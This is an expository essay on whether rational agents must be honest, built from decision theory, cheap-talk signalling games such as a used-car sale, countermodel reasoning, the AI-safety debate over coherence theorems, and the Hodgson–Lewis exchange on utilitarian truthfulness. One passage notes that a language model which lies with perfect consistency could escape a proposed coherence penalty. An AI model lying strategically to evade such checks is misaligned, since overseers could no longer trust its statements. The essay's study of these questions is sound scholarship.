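# Must Rational Agents Be Honest? Arguments from Decision Theory and Game Theory

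## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Game theory extends this to situations where the outcome depends on the choices of several agents. Neither starts from a rule about telling the truth. Economists, philosophers and biologists have all worked on whether such a rule can be derived from them, so that an agent that pursues its goals consistently must for that reason alone be honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, answered in a 2009 blog post that "there is no theorem which proves a rationalist must be honest."

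The laws of probability constrain how strongly a reasoner may believe one thing, given her other beliefs and her evidence, but they don't govern what she tells others. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 70% chance of failing can keep that figure to herself, or give a false one, without making her probabilities any less coherent.

Yudkowsky had noticed that the people he knew who worked hardest at being rational were also unusually honest, and he looked for a psychological explanation. His first guess was that such people respect the truth. His second was that lying to others and lying to oneself use the same mental machinery. As evidence, he offered his own habit of bending small details in conversation towards the way things ought to have gone, before he had time to check them. Someone had urged him to allow himself deliberate lies, on the grounds that a person who does so will feel less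 need to distort her own beliefs. He did not accept this, though he granted that what worked for him might not work for everyone.

If the guess about shared machinery is right, it is a fact about human brains, and it gives a person who wants accurate beliefs a practical reason to avoid lying. Yudkowsky later went further and worked out a code of honesty in *Meta-Honesty*. But the guess does not supply the missing theorem, because an agent that formed its beliefs in one place and its sentences in another would have no such reason to avoid lying. The 2009 sentence remains a negative existence claim, a claim that something does not exist. It can be proved or refuted like any other claim, chiefly with countermodels, which are situations where all the premises of an argument hold and its conclusion fails.

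### Believing truly and speaking truly

In another essay, *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky separates epistemic rationality, which is improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which is achieving what one values. Probability theory governs epistemic rationality. For example, the probability that Bill plays jazz cannot be lower than the probability that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz, since every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. Believing otherwise is a mistake whatever one's goals are, but saying otherwise may not be, since the speaker might be setting a trap in a psychology quiz. Speaking is an action, and the laws of decision theory apply to actions whatever the agent's goals are.

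Wanting to know the truth therefore doesn't commit a rational person to telling it. A competent liar needs accurate beliefs more than most people do, both about the facts and about what her listener will believe.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the basic requirements are that an agent's preferences be complete (of any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitive (if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A). The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money for nothing. Suppose she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, she trades it for B, trades B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A. She wanted to make every trade, yet she ends up with what she started with, minus a dollar. Completeness is more contentious,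 since many philosophers think a rational person may have no view about how two very different options compare.

When outcomes are uncertain, the orthodox rule is to choose the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of the values the agent places on each possible outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule a foundation in 1944 by showing that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and obey a few further principles, she can be described as maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a "minimal account of rationality" because it sets aside which desires are appropriate.

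A rational agent, in this sense, has consistent preferences and chooses what it expects to satisfy them best. It can have any goals, so a swindler can be rational, and so can a saint who is tormented by every falsehood. An argument can derive honesty from rationality by assuming that the agent loves truth, but then the honesty comes from that goal and not from rationality. More interesting arguments don't assume a love of truth and instead add a premise about the situation, such as a shared aim or a penalty for lying. Even a swindler will tell the truth when she expects lying to leave her worse off, which raises the question of how much ordinary honesty can be explained this way.

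### Three standards of honesty

"Honest" is a looser word than "rational", and a proof that agents will be honest in one sense may leave them free to be dishonest in another. An example from *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016), a study of how negotiators mislead each other, illustrates this. A car has failed to start twice in the past year, and a mechanic had to fix it each time. It drives very smoothly, and last week it started without trouble at five degrees below zero Fahrenheit. A buyer asks, "Has this car ever had problems?"

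The seller can lie and say it never has. Or she can describe the smooth ride and the start in the cold. Both statements are true, but the buyer will probably conclude that the car has no history of breakdowns. Rogers and colleagues call this paltering. Now suppose the buyer never asks. He remarks that the car seems to work perfectly and changes the subject, and the seller lets the remark pass. She has said nothing false and did not cause his false belief, but she has not corrected it.

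The weakest standard of honesty forbids only lying, so it rules out only the first reply. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false under the accepted meaning of its words. A second standard forbids deception, which is causing a listener to hold a belief the speaker thinks is false, whether or not the words are literally true. It rules out the smooth ride as well. The third requires the speaker to volunteer what she knows, and only this standard rules out the silence. Here, "honesty" without qualification means not lying.

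How far the standards differ in practice can be calculated from the payoffs. In one of their experiments, Rogers and colleagues fixed the chance of selling the car at 30% after the truth, 60% after the palter and 80% after the lie, with a one-dollar bonus for a sale. They offered the lie and the palter to separate groups, but a seller who could choose any of the three replies and cared only about money would value them at 30, 60 and 80 cents, and would lie. If she also disliked telling a literal lie as much as losing 30 cents, the lie would be worth only 50 cents to her, and she would palter. Any aversion to literal lies equivalent to more than 20 cents would have this effect, but no such aversion, however strong, would get her to mention the mechanic. She would be honest by the first standard, but the buyer still would not know about the breakdowns.

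### Lying without deceiving, and the reverse

The second standard is different from the first, though it looks like a stricter version of it. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2020) defines the two terms so that lying depends on what words mean and deception depends on what listeners believe. Either can therefore occur without the other.

Sobel imagines a language with a message for every set of possible states of the world, where each message means "the true state is in this set". A message is true if the true state is in the set and a lie if it isn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. For a student who scored 72, "the exam mark is between 50 and 80" is true but not the whole truth. Applying these definitions requires no knowledge of the audience.

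Deception does require it. Sobel calls a message deceptive if the speaker had another message available that would have left the listener closer to the truth. With only two possible states, the test is simply whether another message would have led the listener to give the true state a higher probability. This definition is broader than the everyday one, since withholding a fact that one could credibly disclose can count as deceiving. It also implies, as it should, that a speaker cannot deceive a listener who ignores what she says, however wrong his beliefs are.

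The palter about the cold start is a true statement that misleads. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) discusses a false statement that misleads nobody. A servant tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home," when she is upstairs. The visitor understands that she does not wish to see him, as the servant intended.

Philosophers disagree about whether the servant is lying. The traditional definition that Mahon examines requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement, so by that definition he is not. By Sobel's definition, which leaves out this intention, he is lying, though harmlessly. An advantage of leaving it out is that one can tell whether a statement is a lie without first settling how the speaker expected her audience to take it. Sobel also cites an experiment in which the linguists Linda Coleman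 and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight short stories. Whether the speaker believed the statement was false affected their verdicts more than whether it was false or whether the speaker meant to deceive. Under both definitions, a statement can be a lie even if it is true, as long as the speaker believes it is false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking he is somewhere else. The prisoner is lying, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

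Listeners who expect lies complicate matters further. Suppose all applicants for a job add ten points to their exam marks, and all employers, knowing this, subtract ten. An applicant who scored 70 and reports 80 has lied, but employers correctly infer that she scored 70. If she reports 70, they infer that she scored 60, so she has misled them by telling the truth. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models cases of this kind, in which a speaker is penalized separately for departing from the literal truth and for distorting beliefs. A heavier penalty for lying reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because the speaker keeps to the literal meaning of a language that describes her knowledge imperfectly. A heavier penalty for deception makes reports more informative but also more exaggerated.

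### A car for sale

Most arguments about rational honesty concern two parties, one of whom knows something the other would like to know. A simplified used-car sale has this structure. A car is good with probability *q* and bad with probability 1 − *q*, and only the seller knows which it is. She tells the buyer something about the car, and he then either buys it at a set price or leaves. Their payoffs, with the price taken into account, are as follows.

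| What happens | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes a good car | 1 | +1 |
| Buyer takes a bad car | 1 | −1 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

If the car is good, both of them want the sale. If it is bad, only the seller does.

Game theorists call the seller the sender, because she knows something and sends a message, and the buyer the receiver, because he hears the message and acts. The sender's private knowledge is her type, so there are two types of seller here, one with a good car and one with a bad car. She can send one of two messages, "the car is good" or "the car is bad". These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, bind no one, and can't be checked by the buyer before he pays. Many other signals are not cheap talk. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) contrasts a phone message from an old friend, which is easy to leave and can have any content, with the diploma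 on a doctor's wall, since a doctor faces large penalties for misrepresenting her credentials. Finally, the value of *q* and the payoffs are common knowledge, which means that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

A strategy is a complete plan. The seller's strategy specifies what she will say if the car is good and what she will say if it is bad, and the buyer's specifies what he will do after each message, so each has four possible strategies. Players may also randomize. Suppose *q* is 0.6, and the seller always calls a good car good but also calls a bad car good half the time. Of a hundred cars, sixty are good and forty are bad. The buyer will hear "good" about sixty good cars and twenty bad ones, so on hearing it he should put the probability of a good car at 60/80, or 0.75. In general, if sellers of bad cars say "good" with probability *r*, this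 probability is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*). If the buyer's probability of a good car is *p*, buying is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, to him on average. When *p* is 0.75, buying is worth 0.5 and going home is worth 0.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Beliefs fit when the buyer works out his probabilities from the seller's actual strategy, as in the example. If she never sends a certain message, he can't work out probabilities for it this way, and the definition only partly restricts what he would believe on hearing it. To test a proposed equilibrium, we hold the buyer's plan fixed and check whether either type of seller would do better with a different message. Then we hold the seller's plan fixed and check whether the buyer would do better with a different response.

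In a revealing equilibrium, which Sobel calls separating, the receiver can work out everything the sender knows from the message. Here the two types of seller would say different things, as they do when *r* is 0. In a pooling equilibrium, senders with different information send the same message. If *r* is 1, all sellers say "good" and the buyer keeps his initial probability, *q*. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the message gives partial information.

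Neither term implies anything about honesty. If sellers of good cars always say "bad", sellers of bad cars always say "good", and buyers know this, then every statement is a lie, yet every buyer learns exactly what he is getting. Sobel proves more generally that swapping the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, and adjusting the receiver's responses to match, also gives an equilibrium. Conversely, when every seller says "good" and the buyer ignores what he hears, the sellers of bad cars lie but deceive nobody. Sellers do deceive in the example with *r* at one half. A seller who calls a bad car good leaves the buyer 75% confident that it is good, whereas calling it bad would have left him certain that it was bad. The buyer is still misled about this car, even though 75% is exactly right for the cars that sellers call good.

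## What would prove or refute the claim that no proof exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that honesty is "encoded nowhere in probability theory". This is easy to accept, since probability theory places no restriction on speech. Decision theory and game theory do apply to what agents say, so deriving honesty from them is conceivable. Whether such a derivation exists depends on exactly what we are trying to derive.

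"Rational agents must be honest" can mean at least four things:

1. Every rational agent is honest in every situation.
2. In every game, every equilibrium is honest.
3. Every game has at least one honest equilibrium.
4. Rational agents are honest whenever certain stated conditions hold.

One agent with consistent preferences and a good reason to lie refutes the claim that every rational agent must be honest, and one equilibrium that contains a lie refutes the claim that every equilibrium is honest. Refuting the claim that every game has some honest equilibrium takes more work, since a critic must produce a game and show that none of its equilibria is honest. The conditional claim changes with its list of conditions. To refute any version of it, a critic must find a case in which those conditions hold and somebody still lies.

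Each of the first three claims implies the next. If every rational agent were always honest, the players in any equilibrium would be honest, because each does what serves her best given her beliefs. And if every equilibrium were honest, every game that has an equilibrium would have an honest one. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, and David Kreps and Robert Wilson extended this in 1982 to equilibria that include beliefs. So a finite game with no honest equilibrium would refute all three claims, and the used-car sale can be made into such a game.

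### The car sale when six cars in ten are good

Suppose the seller has to list her car on a form that requires her to enter either "good" or "bad". The probability *q* that a car is good is 0.6. As before, the seller gets 1 from any sale, and the buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one.

The only honest strategy is to enter "good" for a good car and "bad" for a bad one. If sellers follow it, the buyer learns each car's quality, so he buys when he reads "good" and leaves when he reads "bad". If the buyer keeps to this plan, the owner of a bad car gets 0 by telling the truth and 1 by entering "good", so she lies. The game therefore has no honest equilibrium. The same reasoning works for any *q* strictly between 0 and 1.

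Every seller can instead enter "good". The buyer then learns nothing from the form. Buying gains him 1 with probability 0.6 and loses him 1 with probability 0.4, for an expected gain of 0.2, so he buys. If he would take "bad" as a sign of a bad car, any seller who entered it would lose her sale. Nobody then gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium in which 40% of sellers lie. There is nothing wrong with their preferences, which only rank a sale above no sale.

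The game has other equilibria. Let *x* be the share of good-car owners who enter "bad", and *y* the share of bad-car owners who do so. Sellers care only about the sale, so if both entries are used, both must sell equally well. Because most cars are good, at least one entry must leave the buyer more than 50% confident that the car is good, and he always buys after that entry. He must therefore always buy after the other one too. He will buy after reading "bad" only if at least half the cars with that entry are good, so in every hundred cars, 60*x* must be at least 40*y*. The number of lies per hundred cars is 60*x* + 40(1 − *y*), or 40 + (60*x* − 40*y*), which is therefore at least 40.

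So at least two sellers in five lie in every equilibrium, though the liars are not always the owners of bad cars. In one equilibrium, every owner of a bad car admits it, while two thirds of the owners of good cars claim that theirs are bad. A buyer who reads "bad" faces forty good cars and forty bad ones, and has no reason to prefer leaving to buying. His average gain is 0.2 in all these equilibria, compared with 0.6 if sellers were honest.

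### When the seller may say nothing

It matters a good deal that the box is compulsory. If sellers could leave it blank and all of them did, the buyer would still think the car is good with probability 0.6, so he would buy. Every seller would make her sale, which is the most she can get, so none could gain by filling in the box, however the buyer would react, and this is an equilibrium in which nobody lies.

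The example generalizes to a small theorem. In any finite cheap-talk game where the sender can stay silent, there is an equilibrium in which she always does. If the receiver ignores anything she says, she gains nothing by speaking, and if she never speaks, he does best by acting on what he already believes. Every such game therefore provably has an equilibrium without lies, but this is little help to a car buyer, who learns nothing from a silent seller.

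If honesty requires the seller to volunteer what she knows, silence does not meet the standard, and neither does any other arrangement. In a revealing equilibrium, the buyer would buy only from the owners of good cars. The owner of a bad car would then copy whatever the owner of a good car wrote or left blank, so adding more messages cannot help.

More strangely, the standard that forbids deception can permit one equilibrium and forbid another that looks identical from outside. By Sobel's test, a silent seller of a bad car deceives the buyer if some other message would have lowered his 60% confidence that the car is good. She therefore deceives him if he would have believed the entry "bad", but not if he would have ignored it. The two equilibria differ only in how he would have reacted to an entry that no seller makes. The same is true with the compulsory box, where all sellers can enter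 "good" without deceiving anyone, provided that the buyer ignores the form.

| Does the car sale have an equilibrium in which sellers... | Box compulsory | Blank allowed |
|---|---|---|
| never lie? | No | Yes |
| never deceive, by Sobel's test? | Yes | Yes |
| reveal everything they know? | No | No |

The two stronger claims, that all equilibria are honest and that all rational agents are honest, remain false even if sellers can stay silent. It is still an equilibrium for every seller to enter "good", as long as buyers treat a blank as a bad sign.

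### Why one countermodel rules out every proof

The car sale with the compulsory box is only one example, but it rules out any proof, from the axioms of decision theory and the definition of equilibrium, that every finite game has an equilibrium without lies. A rule of inference is sound if it never leads from true statements to a false one, in any situation. When every step of a proof is sound, its conclusion is therefore true wherever its premises are true. The car sale satisfies the axioms and the definition, yet it has no equilibrium without lies. Any supposed proof, including one nobody has written yet, must therefore contain a mistake.

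The best-known example comes from geometry. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In 1868, Eugenio Beltrami described a geometry in which the other axioms hold and the parallel postulate fails. This showed that no such derivation exists, so there was no need to check further attempts one by one.

Mathematicians rarely write proofs out as chains of formal steps. According to Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, when they call a theorem proved, they mean they agree that all the ideas are in place for a formal proof that a machine could check. They can be wrong about that, but for the car sale, checking takes only a few subtractions.

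Conversely, if a first-order theory does not prove a statement, there is a countermodel, a situation in which the theory holds and the statement fails. In first-order logic, "all" and "some" range over individual things and not over sets of them. The countermodel's existence follows from the completeness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved for this logic in his 1929 dissertation, which says that any statement true in every situation where the premises are true has a proof from those premises. (This completeness is unrelated to complete preferences.) Makinson (2007), in *Completeness theorems, representation theorems*, describes how both kinds of theorem typically connect the semantic approach to logic, based on the situations in which a statement is true, with the syntactic approach, based on what one can derive by rules.

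The guarantee does not extend beyond first-order logic. In full second-order logic, which also generalizes over sets, no mechanically checkable system of sound rules can prove everything that follows from the premises, so a conclusion may lack both a proof and a countermodel. Decision theory may not fit within first-order logic, because it uses the real numbers, whose usual axioms generalize over sets of numbers. It can be restated in first-order set theory, but if no proof exists, the countermodel guaranteed by Gödel's theorem may be a peculiar universe of sets rather than a recognizable game. The refutation by the car sale still holds, because it depends only on soundness.

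A countermodel rules out only proofs from premises it satisfies. If we add the premise that a false entry costs the seller a fine greater than 1, the owner of a bad car prefers no sale to a lie, and the original car sale, which has no fine, no longer satisfies the premises. Removing premises cannot exclude a countermodel, because a case that satisfies all the premises also satisfies any subset of them. Some impossibility results, such as the proof that a biased expert cannot reveal everything she knows and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting rules, cover whole families of cases, but they too hold only under their own premises.

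Searching the literature for a proof and not finding one is much weaker evidence. Suppose a scholar thinks there is a 50% chance that a proof exists, and an 80% chance that a thorough search would find it if it does. If she finds nothing, the probability that it exists falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would lower it to about 4%. More searches would lower it further but never to zero. These figures also assume that any existing proof is already in print, since a search gives no direct evidence about proofs that nobody has written down.

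### Refuting the claim with a theorem

The direct way to refute the claim that no proof exists is to produce one. A theorem that assumes the agent loves truth would not refute it, because the agent's honesty would then come from its goals rather than its rationality. Any more interesting theorem will also need premises beyond consistent preferences, and people will then dispute whether those premises are part of what "rational" means.

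The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined quarrels of this kind in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), written as a classroom discussion about solids with flat faces. The class starts from Euler's formula, corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil proposes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

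One response is to call the hollow cube a monster, not a genuine polyhedron, and to tighten the definition until it is excluded. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It can save any theorem from any counterexample, but only by redefining the theorem's subject as whatever the theorem happens to be true of. A more cautious pupil restricts the theorem to convex solids, which is safe but does not explain why the formula fails elsewhere. Lakatos thought it more fruitful to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks. The class is studying a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This cannot be done with the hollow cube, because its surface comes in two separate pieces. An improved theorem then includes the explicit condition that this step can be carried out.

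A defender of honesty has the same choices when faced with the owner of the bad car. He can say that a truly rational person would never swindle anyone. That saves his theorem but makes it a claim only about how he uses the word "rational", and the swindler still makes money. Or he can look for the step in his argument that fails. A natural argument is that buyers choose better when they are better informed, that a rational seller wants her buyer to choose well, and that she will therefore inform him. The middle step fails in the car sale, because the seller wants to sell whether the car is good or bad. To repair the argument, he can add the condition that the seller wants the buyer to do what the buyer would do if he knew what she knows. This condition is informative because we can check whether it holds in a given case without first knowing whether the seller is honest.

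It would still be a condition about her goals and her situation. To count as part of rationality, a premise needs support that does not depend on the theorem someone hopes to prove with it. Transitivity has such support, because a trader with intransitive preferences can end up paying a dollar to get back to where she started, which leaves her worse off by her own preferences. The owner of the bad car does better by her own preferences when she lies, so a friend who pointed out the lie would not be telling her about a mistake.

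### The quarrel over coherence theorems

Even the accepted axioms may not all have such support. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which are said to show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. He was disputing Yudkowsky, among others, but his claim has the same form as Yudkowsky's sentence about honesty.

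Thornley went through the theorems that people had cited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to a list of axioms, but it doesn't cover dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences, doesn't cover them either. Richard Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. The Dutch book arguments show that a bettor with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, but they don't constrain her preferences. The closest match Thornley found was the complete class theorem, which does connect undominated policies with expected utility but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

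Like any literature search, this survey could have missed the theorem. But Thornley also had a countermodel. In it, a woman cannot rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. She isn't indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to the egg would not make her prefer it. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function represents them. A trader might try to exploit this by offering her the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she loses a dollar.

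She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. She keeps the album, which she does not rank below the egg. Thornley argued that if such an agent knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, this policy protects her against every trap of this kind and never requires her to act against her preferences. If he is right, an agent can fail to maximize expected utility without following a dominated strategy, so the theorem he could not find cannot be proved.

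Yudkowsky replied by trying to give a proof. An agent with cyclical preferences loses money by trading in circles. If an agent had no preference between two goods, Yudkowsky said, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money-losing cycle. That would leave only agents with complete and transitive preferences, to which he applied the complete class theorem. Thornley answered that an agent with the protective policy would refuse the crucial swap. They also disagreed about what would count as a counterexample. Yudkowsky complained that one could "refute" any such theorem by pointing to a rock, which has no preferences and so never does worse by its own standards. He asked for a powerful agent doing something specific.

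Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Thornley's use of the word "theorem". He pointed out that all theorems have the form "if this, then that", so a result that assumes completeness can still be a theorem. By the end the two men agreed that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it avoids dominated strategies, then it behaves as an expected-utility maximizer. Like much of the quarrel, their remaining disagreement was about wording. They differed on whether people who had left out completeness when writing in English had made an error or merely abbreviated.

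The researcher John Wentworth had once defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), he reversed himself and argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Petersen (2023) disputed this with proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agents choose from the plans they now find acceptable, avoiding any that another of those plans strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proved that agents who apply this rule by backward induction never adopt a strictly dominated plan, even under uncertainty. He also addressed the worry that these agents would come to act as if their preferences were complete, showing that none of the gaps in their preferences close if no new options appear. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws on both Thornley and Petersen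 to conclude that a rational agent need not fit the expected-utility model.

Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) gives a full proof without using traders. Suppose an agent can move from any of several rooms to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. For this policy to be optimal from every starting room, all the rooms must be equally good places to end up. The policy therefore cannot be optimal for an agent that cares at all about which room it ends in. The result assumes no uncertainty and that only the final state has value. Wentworth noted that if the agent can also value what happens along the way, any policy is optimal for some set of values.

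If an agent can value its own acts of speech, then for any pattern of truths and lies, even lying only on Tuesdays, it could have goals that make that pattern optimal. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes numerical penalties for incoherent answers from language models, but includes the caveat that coherence does not restrict which objective explains the behaviour. A model that lied with perfect consistency could therefore avoid any penalty.

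The owner of the bad car is rational whichever side of the dispute is right. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and she maximizes expected utility, so she meets the strictest definition available. Many theorists would relax that definition. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) cites the game theorist Robert Aumann's opinion that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. But dropping an axiom only allows more agents to count as rational, so she would still qualify.

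### A theorem with honesty among its premises

Aumann also proved a famous theorem about agreement, and people usually mention honesty when they state it. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) summarizes the theorem as the claim that honest truth-seeking agents with common priors should not knowingly disagree. Agents have common priors if they would believe the same things given the same information.

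Cowen and Hanson illustrate it with John and Mary, who hear a noise and see a car speeding away. He thinks it was an old tan Ford, and she thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They tell each other their opinions and revise them until the opinions stop changing and are common knowledge. Suppose John then puts the car's age at five years and Mary puts it at seven. These two estimates could be common knowledge in many situations. John's evidence may differ between them, such as a clear view in one and a good memory for cars in another, but his estimate is five in all of them. So if he knew only that he was in one of these situations, his estimate would still be five. By the same reasoning, Mary's would be seven. But then they would have the same information and different estimates, which common priors rule out. The two estimates must therefore have been equal.

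The proof is about what John and Mary believe, and they can learn each other's beliefs from what they say only if they are honest. Suppose Mary recognized the old tan Ford as her brother's. She has the same priors as John and reasons faultlessly from evidence, but she tells him the car was a newer brown Chevy. John trusts her eyesight and believes her. Their beliefs now differ even though they say the same thing, which is consistent with the theorem because John does not know Mary's real opinion. Mary is therefore a counterexample to any attempt to derive honesty from common priors and good reasoning.

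The theorem does not require complete trust. Cowen and Hanson explain that if each person thinks there is only a small chance that the other is lying or has misheard, their opinions can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. If Mary would put the car's age at five years assuming no one has lied or misheard, and at nine otherwise, and she gives the second possibility a probability of 5%, her estimate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 9, or 5.2 years. She did not need to be certain that John was honest, but she assigned the 95% before the conversation began.

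People often disagree knowingly, so at least one of the premises must often be false. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, by which they mean that the people involved systematically break the standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to. They think self-deception usually keeps people from noticing this. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. A professor who sincerely believes this about herself isn't lying when she says so, even if she would criticize the same conceit in a colleague.

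## Shared goals: Hodgson and Lewis on truth-telling among utilitarians

The owner of a bad car lies to get the buyer to do something he would refuse to do if he knew what she knows. People who all wanted the same thing would have no such motive. Act-utilitarians are an extreme case, since they hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would have better consequences, and they agree about which consequences are better. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that lies would be hard to justify among them. In a passage that Adrian Piper (1978) quotes in *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*, Sidgwick argued that an enlightened utilitarian could not defend his own lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in his position to lie, because if everyone were as enlightened as he was, he would have no grounds for expecting the others to act differently.

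D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that perfectly rational act-utilitarians with common knowledge of each other's rationality and utilitarianism would have no reason to tell each other the truth, and no reason to expect it.

### The circle of expectations

Suppose Ben needs to get to the hospital and Ann knows whether the number 4 bus or the number 7 goes there. Both want him to arrive, and he asks her which bus to take. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out Hodgson's reasoning in numbered steps. Applied to this case, they run roughly as follows.

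1. Ann has no attachment to truth as such. She will tell Ben the truth only if that has the best consequences.
2. The truth has good consequences only if Ben acts on it. If he ignores her, it achieves nothing, and if he does the opposite of what she suggests, it sends him the wrong way.
3. So Ann has a reason to tell the truth only if she expects Ben to believe her.
4. Ben has a reason to believe her only if he expects her to tell the truth.
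5. Ben knows all this about Ann, so he can expect the truth only if he thinks she expects him to believe her. She knows this about Ben, and so on.

Ann has a reason to tell the truth only if Ben expects it, and Ben has a reason to expect it only if Ann has a reason to tell it. Hodgson concluded that Ben will not expect the truth and Ann will have no reason to tell it. A society of such people would lose the benefits of communication, which is a terrible result by utilitarian standards.

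Even if Hodgson was right, act-utilitarianism could still be true. According to the handout, his argument might show only that people had better not live by it. But it would seriously weaken any hope of deriving honesty from rationality, because the circumstances are almost as favourable as they could be, since nobody in Hodgson's society has anything to gain at anyone else's expense.

### Two codes that work equally well

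We can treat the bus question as a simple game. Ann and Ben each get 1 if Ben takes the right bus and 0 if he takes the wrong one. Before Ann speaks, Ben thinks the two buses are equally likely to be right. The table gives their average payoff, which is also the probability that Ben reaches the hospital.

| | Ben takes the bus Ann names | Ben takes the other bus | Ben picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
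| Ann names the right bus | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ann names the wrong bus | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ann names a bus at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The truthful code, in the top left corner, is an equilibrium. So is the inverted code, in which Ann always names the wrong bus and Ben always takes the one she didn't name. In the third equilibrium, Ann answers at random and Ben guesses regardless of what she says. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

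More generally, suppose Ann tells the truth with probability *t* and Ben takes the bus she names with probability *b*. He reaches the hospital with probability *tb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.6, a true answer gets him there 60% of the time and a false one 40%, so Ann should tell the truth. If *b* is 0.4, she should lie. The same reasoning applies to Ben, with *t* in place of *b*. Hodgson's circle is inescapable only when both probabilities are exactly one half. Any known departure from one half, however small, gives both players a reason to move further in the same direction, but their shared goal doesn't determine which direction that is.

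A shared goal guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, which was not guaranteed in the car sale. Suppose the common payoff depends only on the facts and on what the listener does, and the speaker has a message for every possible state of the facts. If she always tells the truth and he always makes the best use of it, the outcome is the best possible whatever the facts are, so neither can improve on it. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proved a similar result about act-utilitarians in general. Whenever a group's behaviour has the best possible consequences, each member is doing what act-utilitarianism requires, since otherwise someone could improve the outcome by acting differently. But each member can do what act-utilitarianism requires without the group achieving the best consequences. In Regan's example, two people called Whiff and Poof produce 10 units of good if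 both push a button, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. If each expects the other not to push, both are right to hold back, and they produce 6 units instead of 10.

### Lewis's reply

The American philosopher David Lewis answered Hodgson in a three-page paper, *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), although he rejected utilitarianism himself. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes his opinion that "consequentialism is all wrong as everyday ethics". According to the PhilArchive abstract of Lewis's paper, he objected that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the premises he listed in describing them.

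Hodgson describes Ann and Ben as rational utilitarians who know this about each other. He doesn't say that Ben will find Ann truthful, but Ben can know facts that Hodgson leaves out, such as whether the town has a hospital. Ben may also know that people in this town have answered questions about buses truthfully for years. If he and Ann both know this, he has a reason to believe her, and she has a reason to tell him the truth.

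Lewis already had a theory of how a practice like this sustains itself. In his own abstract of *Convention* (1969), in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, he described conventions as, roughly, regularities in how people solve recurrent coordination problems, where common interest predominates. For example, each driver keeps to the right because the others do, though everyone would have been just as well off keeping to the left. Lewis described the conventions behind systems of communication as conventions to be truthful relative to a particular assignment of truth conditions to sentences.

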